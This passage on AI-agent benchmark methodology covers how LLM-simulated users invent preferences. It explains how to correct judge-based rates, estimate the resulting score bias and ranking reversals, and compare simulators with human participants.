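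The rubric needs a category for invented preferences, or the judge may detect one and have nowhere to record it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes this problem in the judge for a food-ordering agent, which could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge wrote 114 notes about errors in the cart or confirmation step and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the final check didn't use the judge's scores.

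Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of invented preferences that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of clean cases that it leaves alone, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. A judge that flags 160 of 200 invented preferences and 20 of 200 clean cases has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

These rates apply only to the unit on which the tester measured them. If a judge checks single claims and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it will flag about 18% of clean conversations with 20 claims each, assuming its mistakes are independent. To estimate the share of conversations with an invented preference, the tester should measure both rates on whole conversations.

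### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose the judge now reads 1,000 ordinary conversations and flags 200. The true rate is not 20%, because some flags are false alarms and the judge has missed some inventions. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the share *p* that the judge flags is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term is the inventions it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models:

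$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.20 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.70} \approx 0.14$$

About 143 of the 1,000 conversations contain an invented preference. The judge flags 114 of them and misses 29. It also flags 86 of the 857 clean conversations, so 43% of its flags are wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an LLM judge's uncorrected rate is biased unless the judge is perfect. The direction of the bias depends on how common inventions are. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, for example, overstates the rate if fewer than a third of conversations contain an invention and understates it if more than a third do.

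The correction also changes comparisons between simulators. If the judge flags 20% of one simulator's conversations and 15% of another's, the corrected rates are 14% and 7%. The second simulator then invents preferences half as often as the first, whereas the uncorrected rates put it at three-quarters as often. But this assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both simulators. If its specificity for the second is 95%, perhaps because that simulator writes shorter replies, the second's corrected rate is 13%, almost the same as the first's. The tester therefore needs clean and planted cases from every simulator in the comparison.

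The 14% is also uncertain because the tester has only estimated the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that takes this into account and provides code for it. A standard approximation for the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat p) + (1-\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat q_0) + \theta^2\,\text{Var}(\hat q_1)}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

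The table applies it to a judge that flags 100 of 500 ordinary conversations.

| Planted inventions in the test | Clean cases in the test | Estimated true rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 14% | 5–23% |
| 400 | 100 | 14% | 5–23% |
| 100 | 400 | 14% | 8–21% |

Quadrupling the planted inventions hardly helps, but quadrupling the clean cases narrows the interval considerably. Most ordinary conversations are clean, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. A team with limited time should spend more of it on clean cases, especially the difficult ones.

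### Where the correction breaks down

When invented preferences are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 2% of conversations contain an invented preference, the same judge flags 11.4% of conversations, and 86% of its flags are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme example from content moderation. If 0.1% of items violate policy and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

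The estimate can be negative. If the judge has a 10% false-alarm rate but flags only 8% of conversations, the formula gives about −3%. This suggests that the true rate is low, or that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower on these conversations than it was in the test. Reporting the estimate as exactly zero would be misleading.

A judge that flags nothing is also uninformative. In one batch from Zhang and colleagues, the automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, while people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. The formula's denominator is then zero, and no correction can recover the true rate.

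Planted inventions may be easier to catch than natural ones. If the judge catches 80% of planted inventions but only 50% of natural ones, the estimated true rate for a 20% flag rate should be 25% instead of 14%. People therefore still need to read some ordinary transcripts, including ones the judge didn't flag.

Suppose the team reads 100 of the 200 flagged conversations and 100 of the 800 unflagged ones, and finds inventions in 57 of the flagged and 4 of the unflagged. Scaling each group back to its full size gives 114 flagged conversations with inventions and 32 unflagged ones. The judge's sensitivity is then 114 out of 146, or 78%, and the true rate of conversations with inventions is 14.6%. Both figures are rough because the unflagged sample had only 4 conversations with inventions. Calculating sensitivity without scaling would give 57 out of 61, or 93%, which is too high because the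 team read half of the flagged conversations but only an eighth of the unflagged ones.

The annotators should not see the judge's verdicts while they read, and even then their own mistakes carry over into the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with fallible annotators measures its agreement with them, not its accuracy. If the annotators' error rates are known, a further correction is possible, but it assumes the judge and the annotators make mistakes independently. That assumption seems doubtful for invented preferences, because people and models may both accept a plausible guess based on the persona. The deleted-line test avoids this problem because the tester knows which line supported the answer and has removed it.

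## Working out how far inventions change an agent's score

Suppose the simulated user invents a preference in 14% of a benchmark's conversations. That rate alone isn't enough to correct an agent's score, because the agent may succeed in some of those conversations anyway and would have failed others even with a faithful user.

### A formula for the bias

Let *s* be the agent's success rate with a faithful user, *c* the share of episodes with an invention, and *f* the agent's success rate in those episodes. The observed score and its bias are

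$$\text{observed} = (1-c)\,s + c f, \qquad \text{bias} = \text{observed} - s = c\,(f - s)$$

If an agent succeeds in 80% of episodes with a faithful user and 20% of episodes with an invention, and 15% of episodes contain an invention, its observed score is 71%. The bias is −9 points relative to its score with faithful users.

The formula assumes that the episodes with inventions were no harder than the rest. If inventions are more common in hard tasks, *s* should be the success rate the agent would have had in those episodes with a faithful user. If that rate were 50%, the bias would be 0.15 × (0.20 − 0.50), or −4.5 points, which is half as large.

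The value of *s* also depends on the answer key. If the key accepts only one of two flights that would suit the customer, *s* is low even with a faithful user, and the formula doesn't include that loss in the bias.

### Why the bias differs between agents

Inventions come mostly from silent questions, so an agent that asks more of them will usually have a higher *c*. Suppose the simulated user invents a preference in answer to 4% of silent questions, independently each time. An agent that asks one such question per episode has a *c* of 4%, while one that asks four has a *c* of 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. The second agent may just be more careful about checking what the customer wants.

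*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, measured user errors separately for three agents. When GLM-5.2 played the user, a judge model found critical user errors in 23.9% of conversations with GLM-5.2 as the agent, 22.1% with Qwen3.5-397B and 18.3% with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. When Qwen3.5-397B played the user, the rates for the same agents were 50.0%, 45.6% and 34.3%. These figures cover every kind of critical error, not only inventions, and the number of questions the agents asked may not explain the differences. Still, a single error rate for the simulator would be wrong for at least some of the agents.

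Such differences can reverse a ranking:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a faithful user (*s*) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Episodes with an invention (*c*) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Success in those episodes (*f*) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Observed score | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Agent A is 4 points better than agent B but appears almost 3 points worse. With agent B's numbers fixed, the ranking flips once more than about 10% of agent A's episodes contain an invention. Running the benchmark more times doesn't help, because the extra runs only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

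### When inventions help or cancel out

If *f* is higher than *s*, inventions raise the score. This happens when the simulated user tends to make up the answer listed in the key, such as the original payment method. An agent with an *s* of 0.70 and an *f* of 0.90 gains 3 points if 15% of its episodes contain such an invention.

Helpful and harmful inventions can also cancel out, so an accurate average score doesn't prove that the simulated user is faithful to its profile. Suppose *s* is 0.80, 10% of episodes contain an invention that cuts the success rate to 0.20, and another 30% contain one that raises it to 1. These inventions change the average score by −6 and +6 points, so it stays at 0.80 even though the user invented something in 40% of the episodes.

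If two agents' scores are biased by the same amount, the gap between them is still correct. This requires *c* × (*f* − *s*) to be equal for both agents, which is hard to guarantee when one asks more questions than the other.

### The effect on pass^k

For a perfect agent that fails only when the user makes a critical error, pass^k is the average over tasks of $(1-c_i)^k$, where $c_i$ is the critical-error rate in task *i*. With the 12% rate that Barres and colleagues found in retail, the agent's average reward is 88%. Its pass^8 depends on how the errors are spread:

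| Where the errors occur | Average reward | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, in 12% of runs | 88% | 36% |
| Half of the tasks, in 24% of runs | 88% | 56% |
| A quarter of the tasks, in 48% of runs | 88% | 75% |
| 12% of the tasks, in every run | 88% | 88% |

Invented preferences probably cluster in a few tasks, since a gap in a profile affects only the task that uses it. Other errors, such as ending the conversation early, could occur in almost any task. A benchmark author can check for clustering by counting the critical errors in each task. If each of 100 tasks is run 8 times, a 12% error rate means 96 errors. There could be about one per task, or they could fill all 8 runs of 12 tasks that need a better profile.

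In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the same agent's average quality score barely changed across five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. Its results on individual cases were less stable. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user persona, the agent passed the formal checks every time in 15, failed every time in one and had mixed results in the other 16. Its pass^5 on those checks would be 47%. The mixed cases make up half of the benchmark, though the paper describes them as a small set. Some of this instability comes from the agent itself, so it can't all be attributed to the simulated user.

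### Swapping the simulator

The most common way to look for bias is a simulator swap. Researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with two different models playing the user, then average the difference in reward across tasks. Comparing rewards on the same task removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

In published tests, swapping the model that plays the user has changed one agent's average score by 15.2 points (Jain and Sandhu), about nine points (Seshadri and colleagues), and about five points (Chen and colleagues, whose simulated user has stored answers). *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training a language model, reports a larger shift after testing four agents on τ²-bench with three simulators. The agent GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% in retail when Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and 80.7% when Sonnet 5 did. Scores were highest with Sonnet 5 in all twelve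 combinations of agent and domain, and the paper's main results use it as the simulator.

The rankings in *Rufus-Air* changed less than the scores. The four agents ranked in the same order in telecom with every simulator, and an early version of the paper's own model always came first in retail, though by only 0.2 points when Sonnet 5 was the simulator. Most of the bias seems to have been common to all the agents.

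*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a Korean language model, contains an example of each outcome. Switching the simulated user from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 lowered HyperCLOVA's retail score by 4.4 points and GPT-5.1's by 4.5, so the gap between the two agents hardly changed. In telecom, the same switch raised HyperCLOVA from 65.1% to 92.3% but GPT-5.1 only from 80.9% to 81.2%, so HyperCLOVA went from 16 points behind to 11 points ahead. Anyone comparing telecom scores from different papers could therefore mistake a 27-point difference caused by the simulated user for an improvement in the agent.

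*SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests agents in long coding sessions, also found that the ranking of two agents reversed when the model simulating the user changed. The GPT-5.5 agent led the Claude Opus 4.8 agent by 2.6 points when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, but trailed it by 6.7 points when GPT-5.5 did. The percentages are consistent with 75 tasks run once each. If so, the first lead was only two tasks and could easily be chance.

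Yano and colleagues kept GLM-5.2 as the simulated user but translated its standing rules from Japanese into English and added an instruction to speak Japanese. With the English rules, the retail failures that a judge model attributed to the user fell by about half or more for all five agents. Among the agents, gpt-oss-120b dropped from third to last, and GLM-5.2 overtook Qwen3.5-397B for first.

| What changed about the user | Agents compared | Scores before | Scores after |
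|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom: GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 | HyperCLOVA X and GPT-5.1 | 65.1% and 80.9% | 92.3% and 81.2% |
| *SWE-INTERACT*: Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 25.3% and 22.7% | 24.0% and 30.7% |
| *J-tau* retail: Japanese to English rules | gpt-oss-120b and llm-jp-4.1-33b | 75.7% and 68.4% | 75.4% and 76.0% |

None of these reversals proves that inventions can reorder agents, because swapping the user model also changes how much the user discloses, how well it operates its tools and when it stops. In *J-tau*, most of the user-caused failures came from the user ending the conversation early. In *SWE-INTERACT*, GPT-5.5 revealed the requirements over more turns than Opus 4.7 did, and the paper credits the better results to agents eventually getting all the requirements.

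The models can also differ in ways unrelated to how they treat the profile. Seshadri and colleagues note that a newer model may have seen the benchmark in its training data, and they couldn't separate the effect of this from that of greater ability. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data-visualisation agents, attributes differences in agents' performance mainly to the simulator's intelligence. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models manage people's emotions, each of two simulators gave a higher score to its own model. Yano and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the errors that GLM-5.2 made when simulating a user and found none.

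An author could isolate the effect of inventions by running the same user model with and without a reply checker, changing nothing else. The difference in the agent's score would then come from the replies that the checker changed, although some of those would be faithful replies that it rejected by mistake.

### How much of a difference is noise

Two runs with the same simulator also give different scores. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, the simulated user speaks only after the agent's first attempt fails, so first attempts should have the same results with or without the simulated user. But first-attempt results flipped between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), even with the agent's model at temperature 0.

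For a swap with one run per task under each simulator, the standard error of the average difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{share of tasks that flip}}{\text{number of tasks}}}$$

If 11.5% of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks flipped by chance, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a difference of up to 6 points in either direction could be noise. Running each task four times under each simulator would cut that 6-point margin to about 3. Customer-service tasks may flip more or less often than web-development tasks, so an author should measure the rate by running one simulator twice before comparing it with another.

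The result from *WatchPoint* also rules out attributing all the variation between τ-bench runs to the simulated user, even though Yao and colleagues set only the user's temperature above 0. If an agent still varies at temperature 0, some of the variation comes from the agent.

The law of total variance provides a way to separate the two. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses it to distinguish real differences between automatically improved agents from noise in testing them. For a simulated user, the author can stop a conversation at a silent question, draw several replies *u* from the simulator, and continue several times from each one. The variance of the reward *r* then splits into

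$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\text{Var}(r \mid u)\big] + \text{Var}_u\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big)$$

The first term is the variation that remains when the reply is fixed, and the second is the variation due to the reply.

Suppose the user answers "Morning" half the time and "Evening" the other half, and the answer key lists only the morning flight. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs after "Morning" and never after "Evening". The total variance in success is 0.2475, of which 0.2025, or 82%, comes from the user's reply. An author who saw only the 45% success rate might conclude that the agent is unreliable. The remaining 18% doesn't come purely from the agent, because the simulated user keeps talking after this turn.

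The best way to spend a fixed number of runs depends on the purpose. With *N* replies and *K* continuations from each, the variance of the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}_u\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_u\big[\text{Var}(r \mid u)\big]}{K}\right)$$

In the flight example, 100 replies with one continuation each give a standard error of 5 points, while 20 replies with five continuations each give 10 points. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that, for reworded coding tasks on a fixed budget, one run per variant gives the most precise average. But finding the cause of the variation takes at least two continuations per reply, because one can't separate differences between replies from differences between continuations of the same reply.

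The same method works for whole benchmark runs. Seshadri and colleagues ran each of their four simulators three times. Scores from the same simulator typically had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. After removing the spread explained by this noise, the standard deviation between simulators was about 3.8 points. The choice of simulator therefore affected scores somewhat more than random variation in a single run did, though four simulators are too few to estimate this precisely.

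A simulated user that invents the same preference in every run can bias an agent's score without adding to the variation between runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, three complete runs gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two agents, and the agents' ranks didn't change. The scores could still be biased in this way. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times it. *VitaBench* (2025) resampled from 32 trials and chose four runs as the best balance of precision and cost. Four may be enough for an average, but estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs per task.

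### Replaying from the invented turn

A replay directly estimates the effect of one invention. In the earlier lamp exchange, Nadia Cole's profile doesn't mention payment and the answer key lists her credit card, but the simulated user says "PayPal, please."

1. Restore the conversation and the database to the moment before this reply.
2. Continue ten times from "PayPal, please" and ten times from a faithful reply, such as "Either is fine, just pick one."
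3. Subtract the success rate after the faithful reply from the success rate after the invented one. This is *f* − *s* for the episode.
4. Repeat this for a random sample of inventions, including ones from successful runs, then multiply the average difference by *c* to get the bias.

The continuations from the original reply are necessary because the agent might do better on a second attempt even without the correction. Replaying only failed runs with the corrected reply would make every lucky success look like a benefit of the correction.

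An agent that uses PayPal because the customer asked for it always fails under this key, which accepts only one card. If the customer instead replies "Either is fine" and the agent picks a payment method at random, it succeeds about half the time. Correcting the reply therefore recovers only about half of the loss, and the rest is due to the key. Running the replay under both this key and one that accepts either method would show how much the original reply and the key each lower the score.

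The corrected reply can distort the result if it contains a hint or sounds unlike the rest of the conversation. The simulated user may also invent the same preference again one turn later. Replays cover only the inventions that somebody found, so if the obvious ones do more damage than the subtle ones, the estimate will overstate the average effect.

Zhou and colleagues used a related method to test scorers, but planted the faults from the start of the session. Telling the simulated user to favour one agent shifted the agents' scores and ranks. A hidden instruction to invent a preference would work the same way, and the change in score would include any effects of the invention on the rest of the conversation. However, planted inventions might be cruder than natural ones, and the instruction could change the user's behaviour in other ways.

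### Comparing runs with and without an invention

The easiest way to estimate the effect is to use existing runs. Annotators or a tested judge model label each run by whether it contains an invention, and the author compares the success rates of the two groups. This comparison can be badly misleading if it pools all the tasks.

Suppose inventions have no effect on whether an agent succeeds. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs of an easy task and 30% of runs of a hard one, with 100 runs of each. The simulated user invents something in 10 runs of the easy task and 90 runs of the hard one. Over both tasks, the agent succeeds in 84% of runs without an invention and 36% of runs with one. This 48-point difference arises entirely because the user invents things more often in the hard task.

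Comparing runs within each task avoids this. If $m_t$ runs of task *t* contain an invention, and $f_t$ and $s_t$ are the success rates with and without one, the estimated bias over *N* runs is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t\,(f_t - s_t)$$

Jain and Sandhu estimated how each error family affects the reward by comparing episodes from the same simulator and domain. They had only one run per task for each simulator, so they couldn't compare within tasks, and task difficulty may explain part of the effects. Their numbers still give a rough idea of the size of the bias. They counted 134 goal deviations in 2,618 episodes. If each was in a separate episode, *c* is about 5%, and the large effect they estimated for this family makes the bias about −2.6 points. The 480 premature disclosures had a much smaller estimated effect, which makes their bias only −0.8 points. The median effect of premature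 disclosure was positive, so it helped the agent in some combinations of simulator and domain and hurt it in others.

Even among runs of the same task, an invention may occur because the run was already going wrong. A confused agent may ask more questions, and each one that the profile doesn't answer gives the simulated user another chance to invent something. Chen and colleagues found that agents asked close to the necessary number of questions when they succeeded, but anywhere from three too few to four too many when they failed. Comparing runs with and without inventions would therefore attribute to inventions some failures that the agent caused. Comparing only runs in which the agent asked the same unanswered question would reduce this problem, but not if the agent had already made a mistake by then.

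Asking a judge model which failures were the user's fault doesn't show how far inventions change an agent's score. In *J-tau*, after the change to English rules, gpt-oss-120b had 7 fewer failures blamed on the user, but failures blamed on the agent rose from 61 to 70 and it had one fewer success. This could be chance, or some of the runs the user spoiled may have been going to fail anyway. Looking only at failures also misses the inventions that helped the agent.

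The within-task comparison is impossible when every run of a task contains an invention, because there are no clean runs to compare against. The profile for such a task likely has a serious gap, and the remedy is to repair the profile and run the task again.

Yano and colleagues repaired several faulty τ-bench tasks and measured how agents' scores changed. One fault they describe is a profile that doesn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so matching the answer key depends on luck. On the six airline tasks they repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 27.8% to 77.8%, and GLM-5.2's from 33.3% to 77.8%. A 50-point gain on six of the domain's 50 tasks raises the overall score by 6 points. The success rate of the weaker gpt-oss-20b fell from 33.3% to 11.1%. The faults had mainly lowered the strong agents' scores, which made the differences between strong and weak agents look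 smaller than they were.

This comparison has confounds too. The repaired tasks were in Japanese and the originals in English, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 10 points lower in Japanese on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair. The repairs also covered tasks that were unsolvable for other reasons, and each success rate comes from only 18 runs. To isolate the effect of the gap in the profile, an author would run the old and new profiles in the same language, with the same simulator and answer key.

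## Comparing simulated users with real people

Even when profiles are complete and the simulated user follows them, a benchmark can misjudge how an agent would do with real customers. To measure that error, researchers have put people in the simulator's place or built simulators from records of what people wrote. They mainly studied how closely simulators resemble people. None set out to count the preferences that simulators invent, but some of their transcripts and error labels are relevant to that problem.

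### Participants as retail customers

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom completed four τ-bench retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. They removed names and personality traits from the written briefs and told participants not to make up information. Participants who didn't know something could say so and ask the agent to look it up.

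The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the American sessions. With simulated users, its average on the same tasks was 50%, which follows from how the researchers chose them. Similar averages can hide larger differences at each level of difficulty, so they calculated an expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level *i* with each kind of user, and $w_i$ is the share of human sessions at that level. The error was 15.1 points. On tasks the agent had never solved with a simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of human sessions. On tasks it had solved three times out of five with a simulated user, it succeeded in only 39.0%.

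Chance probably explains part of the result for the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so choosing tasks with no successes includes some that the agent can sometimes solve. Their scores would rise in new runs even with the same simulator. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could account for much of the drop.

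The same problem affects a follow-up test in which the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite. The number of successes changed on 11 of the 18 tasks, and the researchers conclude that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if every task's true success rate were exactly its first measured rate, we would expect seven or eight tasks to change by chance alone.

The results also differed between groups of speakers:

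| Participants | Agent's success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. One group included only White participants and the other only Black participants, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

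Every group's ECE uses the same simulated results, so a group whose average is far from 50% must have a high ECE. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the difference in averages alone accounts for about 10.6 points of the group's 20.3-point ECE. Making the simulated user less polite lowered its average to 46.7%. This reduced the group's ECE by 4.9 points but raised the ECE for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points, because a single simulated average can't match both groups.

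The error types give an indirect hint about how often users invent information. An agent makes an argument error when it takes the right action with the wrong details, such as refunding the wrong card, and an invented preference would often cause one. Argument errors occurred in 32.2% of simulated sessions, 25.2% of sessions with Standard American English speakers and 39.0% of sessions with African American Vernacular English speakers. However, a forgotten detail or a misunderstanding by the agent looks the same in the database, so these figures don't measure how often people or simulators invent information.

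### The User-Sim Index

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues had 451 American participants play the user with a GPT-5.2 agent, covering all 165 original τ-bench tasks with three sessions per task. They then had 31 models play the user with the same agent and tasks, and summarised how closely each model resembled the participants in a score called the User-Sim Index.

Four of its six components describe behaviour: communication style, information pattern, clarification and reaction to errors. Each is an average over several measurements, such as the percentage of turns that contain a polite word. If a measurement is *M* for the model and *H* for people, its score is

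$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

People were polite in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48. Turns of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7.

The fifth component uses the ECE, here with five difficulty levels. The sixth, Eval, measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings in a survey after the conversation. The index is the plain average:

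$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

To find out what score a real person would get, the researchers compared the participants with one another.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Eval | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
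| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 models. HumanLM-opinion has the lowest, even though its developers trained it specifically to imitate people.

The index can be a poor guide for an author who mainly wants realistic agent scores, because only one of its six components measures task outcomes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes, but its ECE equals the ECE between groups of people. The Eval component doesn't matter in a benchmark where a program does the scoring.

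The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the human sessions. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this "easy mode" to simulators cooperating too much and disclosing information early, but they didn't test whether changing that behaviour alone would remove the difference.

In the survey, participants also judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the sessions with a task reward of 0. A participant who invented a preference would produce this mismatch, because the agent would give her what she asked for but not what the answer key lists. So would a participant who forgot part of the brief, accepted the wrong item without noticing, or had a task with a faulty key. Someone would have to compare those sessions with their briefs to find out how many contain invented preferences.

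Neither study had people try a second agent, so neither shows whether simulators rank agents as people would. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks and checking whether the ranking holds. On a reasonable budget, this check can detect only large reversals. If agents succeed about 60% of the time, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes roughly 1,500 human sessions per agent, or somewhat fewer if both do the same tasks.

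### Where word patterns mislead

The behavioural components rely on word lists and text patterns, which take few resources to run and are easy to reproduce but don't account for context. For example, one pattern counts "instead" as a sign that the user is changing strategy, but a customer who writes "I'd like the red one instead" to a shop that handles exchanges is only stating her request.

Another pattern counts "not sure" as uncertainty. A simulated user whose profile omits the order number might truthfully say, "I'm not sure what the number is." The index counts this the same way as being unsure what to buy. A simulator that follows a sensible rule for missing facts could therefore score lower.

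Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that word matching is approximate. The error-reaction component counts emotional and accusatory words in every turn, whether or not the agent has just made an error. They haven't measured how often the matches are correct, but they checked their finding about style with a separate formality classifier, which rated 70% of a simulator's turns as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

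Better word lists wouldn't help the index detect invented details. "Visa, please" and "PayPal, please" have the same length and the same polite word, so they score the same even if the profile specifies one of them. This is consistent with the planted-fault test, in which the behavioural part of the index detected none of the ten faults.

Asking a model to act more like a person can also backfire. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of turns with uncertain wording rose from 7% to 13%, further above the human share of 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29.

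### Separating the user's failures from the agent's

*CUEing User Simulators* reuses 483 of these human sessions to test whether simulated users lead the agent to the same successes and failures. Its method, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), turns a conversation into a list of numbers describing how a person behaves. A small model turns those numbers into written instructions such as "Use short, casual fragments". Another model plays the user by following these instructions along with the ordinary task profile. CUE can imitate a particular participant or generate a new kind of user.

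The main comparison uses ordinary success rates. A supplementary one removes failures that a labelling model, GPT-5.6 Terra, attributed to the user or the test environment. With $n_S$ successes and $n_A$ failures attributed to the agent, the adjusted rate is

$$\frac{n_S}{n_S + n_A}$$

| User | Success rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini with the standard prompt | 0.70 | 0.81 |
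| GPT-5.4 Mini with CUE, imitating participants | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The adjustment reduces the difference between people and simulators from 9 points to 6. The paper warns that the adjustment removes different episodes from each group, so the remaining ones may not be equally difficult. The adjustment also keeps every success, even if the user helped by happening to name the right option.

CUE did not bring GPT-5.4 Mini's overall success rate closer to the human rate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard prompt came closer, with a success rate of 0.40 compared with 0.26 for CUE. CUE clearly helped only with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, where the success rate was 0.73 with CUE and 0.40 with the standard prompt.

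That last 0.40 may be a misprint. The value and its confidence interval are identical to Llama's, and it doesn't fit the paper's other counts. The person and the simulator both failed in 212 matched pairs with the standard Gemini prompt, close to the 196 for CUE, but in 347 with the standard Llama prompt. If Gemini's success rate were 0.40, its count should be nearer to Llama's.

In Zhou and colleagues' sessions with human users, the labelling model attributed 21% of failures to the user. Seshadri and colleagues, who assigned blame themselves, attributed 62.2% of the failures in their human sample to the user. The studies also used different agents and task selections, and Zhou and colleagues had filtered out sessions in which participants played their roles badly. It is therefore unclear how often people cause a failure on these tasks, let alone how often they do so by inventing something.

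One retail task shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The customer wants to exchange a pair of earbuds for the cheapest other pair in the same order with a certain level of water resistance. That pair costs $232.49, but the shop also stocks one for $226.49 that isn't in the order. In one human session, the participant asked for "the cheapest option", the agent proposed the $226.49 pair and the participant agreed.

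When CUE imitated this participant, the simulated user stated the restriction correctly but then accepted the same wrong pair in one of three runs. The standard simulator got the task right every time. The paper presents the wrong choice as a successful reproduction of a human failure, but it is a critical error by the standard of profile fidelity.

In another conversation about the same task, the agent listed the $226.49 pair, which the task excluded, and the user chose it against the brief. The labels attribute the error to the agent for offering the pair. A rule that attributes the error to the agent whenever it offers a wrong option will undercount the user's wrong choices, including invented ones.

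### Writing styles from real conversations

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bases 7,275 user descriptions on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each description includes up to 15 commands about writing style. Most also include examples from the person's own messages, and some give details such as age or education. The prompt tells the simulator to take what the user says from the task and how they say it from the description, so the descriptions supply no preferences about refunds or flights.

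The researchers had a judge model compare simulated conversations with the originals on five aspects of behaviour, such as tone and pacing. Adding descriptions of the user's manner raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. They then gave randomly chosen descriptions to six simulators on τ-bench. The agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks, compared with the same tasks without descriptions.

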